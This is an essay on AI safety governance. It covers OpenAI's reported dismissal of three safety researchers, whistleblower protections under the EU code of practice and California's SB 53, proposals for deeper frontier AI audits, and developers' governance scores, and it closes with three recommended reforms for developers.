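On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this "a significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

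The researchers told their side in social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she said its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
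- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed OpenAI had put its short-term interests ahead of safety.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them out of habit, so their use doesn't show whether the researchers leaked anything.

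Both accounts could be partly true. Safety staff can break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who make trouble. Neither side has described a particular objection to a safety judgment that led to the dismissals. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI had written down the rules before the conduct, and whether it dismissed other employees for the same conduct. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, even careful employees could have misjudged the limits.

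Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step, 爱范儿 reported. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI the same question, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any.

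The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever the true reason for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had left people at OpenAI afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside experts were still allowed. As the three employees who were dismissed, they aren't neutral witnesses. Many of their coworkers had also been willing to take a public position, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with outside auditors. OpenAI has since signed up four auditors, though with limited access.

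A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a page on what staff may tell outside safety groups, through which channels, and who can approve an exception. It should also give dismissed safety staff a written reason, and let someone who doesn't report to the same executives review the decision before it takes effect. If the dismissal is justified, these steps will help the company show that.

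### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating what developers reward. The July 2025 code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The code's examples include giving safety staff enough independence, setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments, and letting people challenge decisions. It also suggests surveying staff anonymously on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, checking whether they use the reporting channels, and reminding them of the whistleblower policy every year.

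An anonymous survey is inexpensive and would let a developer compare itself with the NRC's 68%. But the code lists these measures only as examples, so a company can sign it without running a survey or changing how it promotes people. Regulators will also struggle to prove that an incentive caused a biased assessment, for the same reasons that a promotion audit needs so many people.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives individual employees firmer rights. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the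 report, and pass reports to directors each quarter.

If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection doesn't cover contractors, and the law's list of protected reports doesn't include messages to outside research groups such as METR or Redwood. The law also doesn't clearly help someone who thinks a risk estimate is too low but can't point to a specific danger. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

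Illinois has gone further on audits and will require large frontier developers to have independent ones every year from 2028, according to a July 2026 explanation by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its written framework could find a skipped test or a missing approval. To find out whether the company rewards confident writing, the auditor would need to see promotion records and drafts and talk to staff.

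### What a deeper audit could see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors that kind of access. Auditors would use governance records and staff interviews to examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors get more private information and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at levels 3 and 4.

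Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own criteria, and companies could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. People moving between AI developers and audit firms would face a waiting period in both directions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding would expire when they stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors reassess governance and safety culture periodically, because these change more slowly than models.

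Interviews could expose doubts that never reached a document. But interviewers may give too much weight to the most articulate employees. They could choose some interviewees at random and compare what people say with earlier drafts. Employees will also speak more freely if managers don't know who took part. Audits could become a checkbox exercise, as the Nimrod's independent review did. Brundage and colleagues recognize this risk and propose a separate body to supervise the auditors.

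### How developers score on paper

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 evaluation assessed risk culture as part of risk governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight and transparency. The median developer scored 20% on governance as a whole, while a company combining the best practices of all twelve developers would have scored 75%. This gap was larger than in any other area, which suggests that most developers could improve quickly by copying competitors. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

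These scores describe what developers have promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that actual practice may differ. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The NRC would score well because it has detailed rules against reprisal, even though most of its staff wouldn't use the program those rules protect. A developer with a low score might have managers who welcome bad news but have never written a policy about it. To find out how people behave, an evaluator would need surveys, records of how managers handled past objections, and information about the later careers of those who objected.

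### If a developer can do only three things next quarter

1. Attach dissent records to the next launch decision, and require the executive who decides to answer each one in writing before release. This costs a few pages and can affect a decision within weeks. It also creates a list of objectors, whose reviews and promotions the board can check a year later.
2. Move the appointment, pay and promotion of internal reviewers from the people who run launches to a board committee. The experiment with pollution auditors in India is the strongest evidence for any of these reforms, though it changed several things at once. The company can do this without knowing whether its problem is fluency, conformity or commercial pressure, since the change weakens all three.
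3. Start recording private forecasts on the main claims in each risk report. They won't improve the next launch much, but the company can't recover them later, and it will need about a year of them to see whether the people it promotes are accurate.

The company should wait until those forecasts exist before changing the promotion criteria for everyone else. If it changed them now, the committee would still have little evidence of candidates' accuracy, and candidates would compete to describe their own calibration most persuasively.
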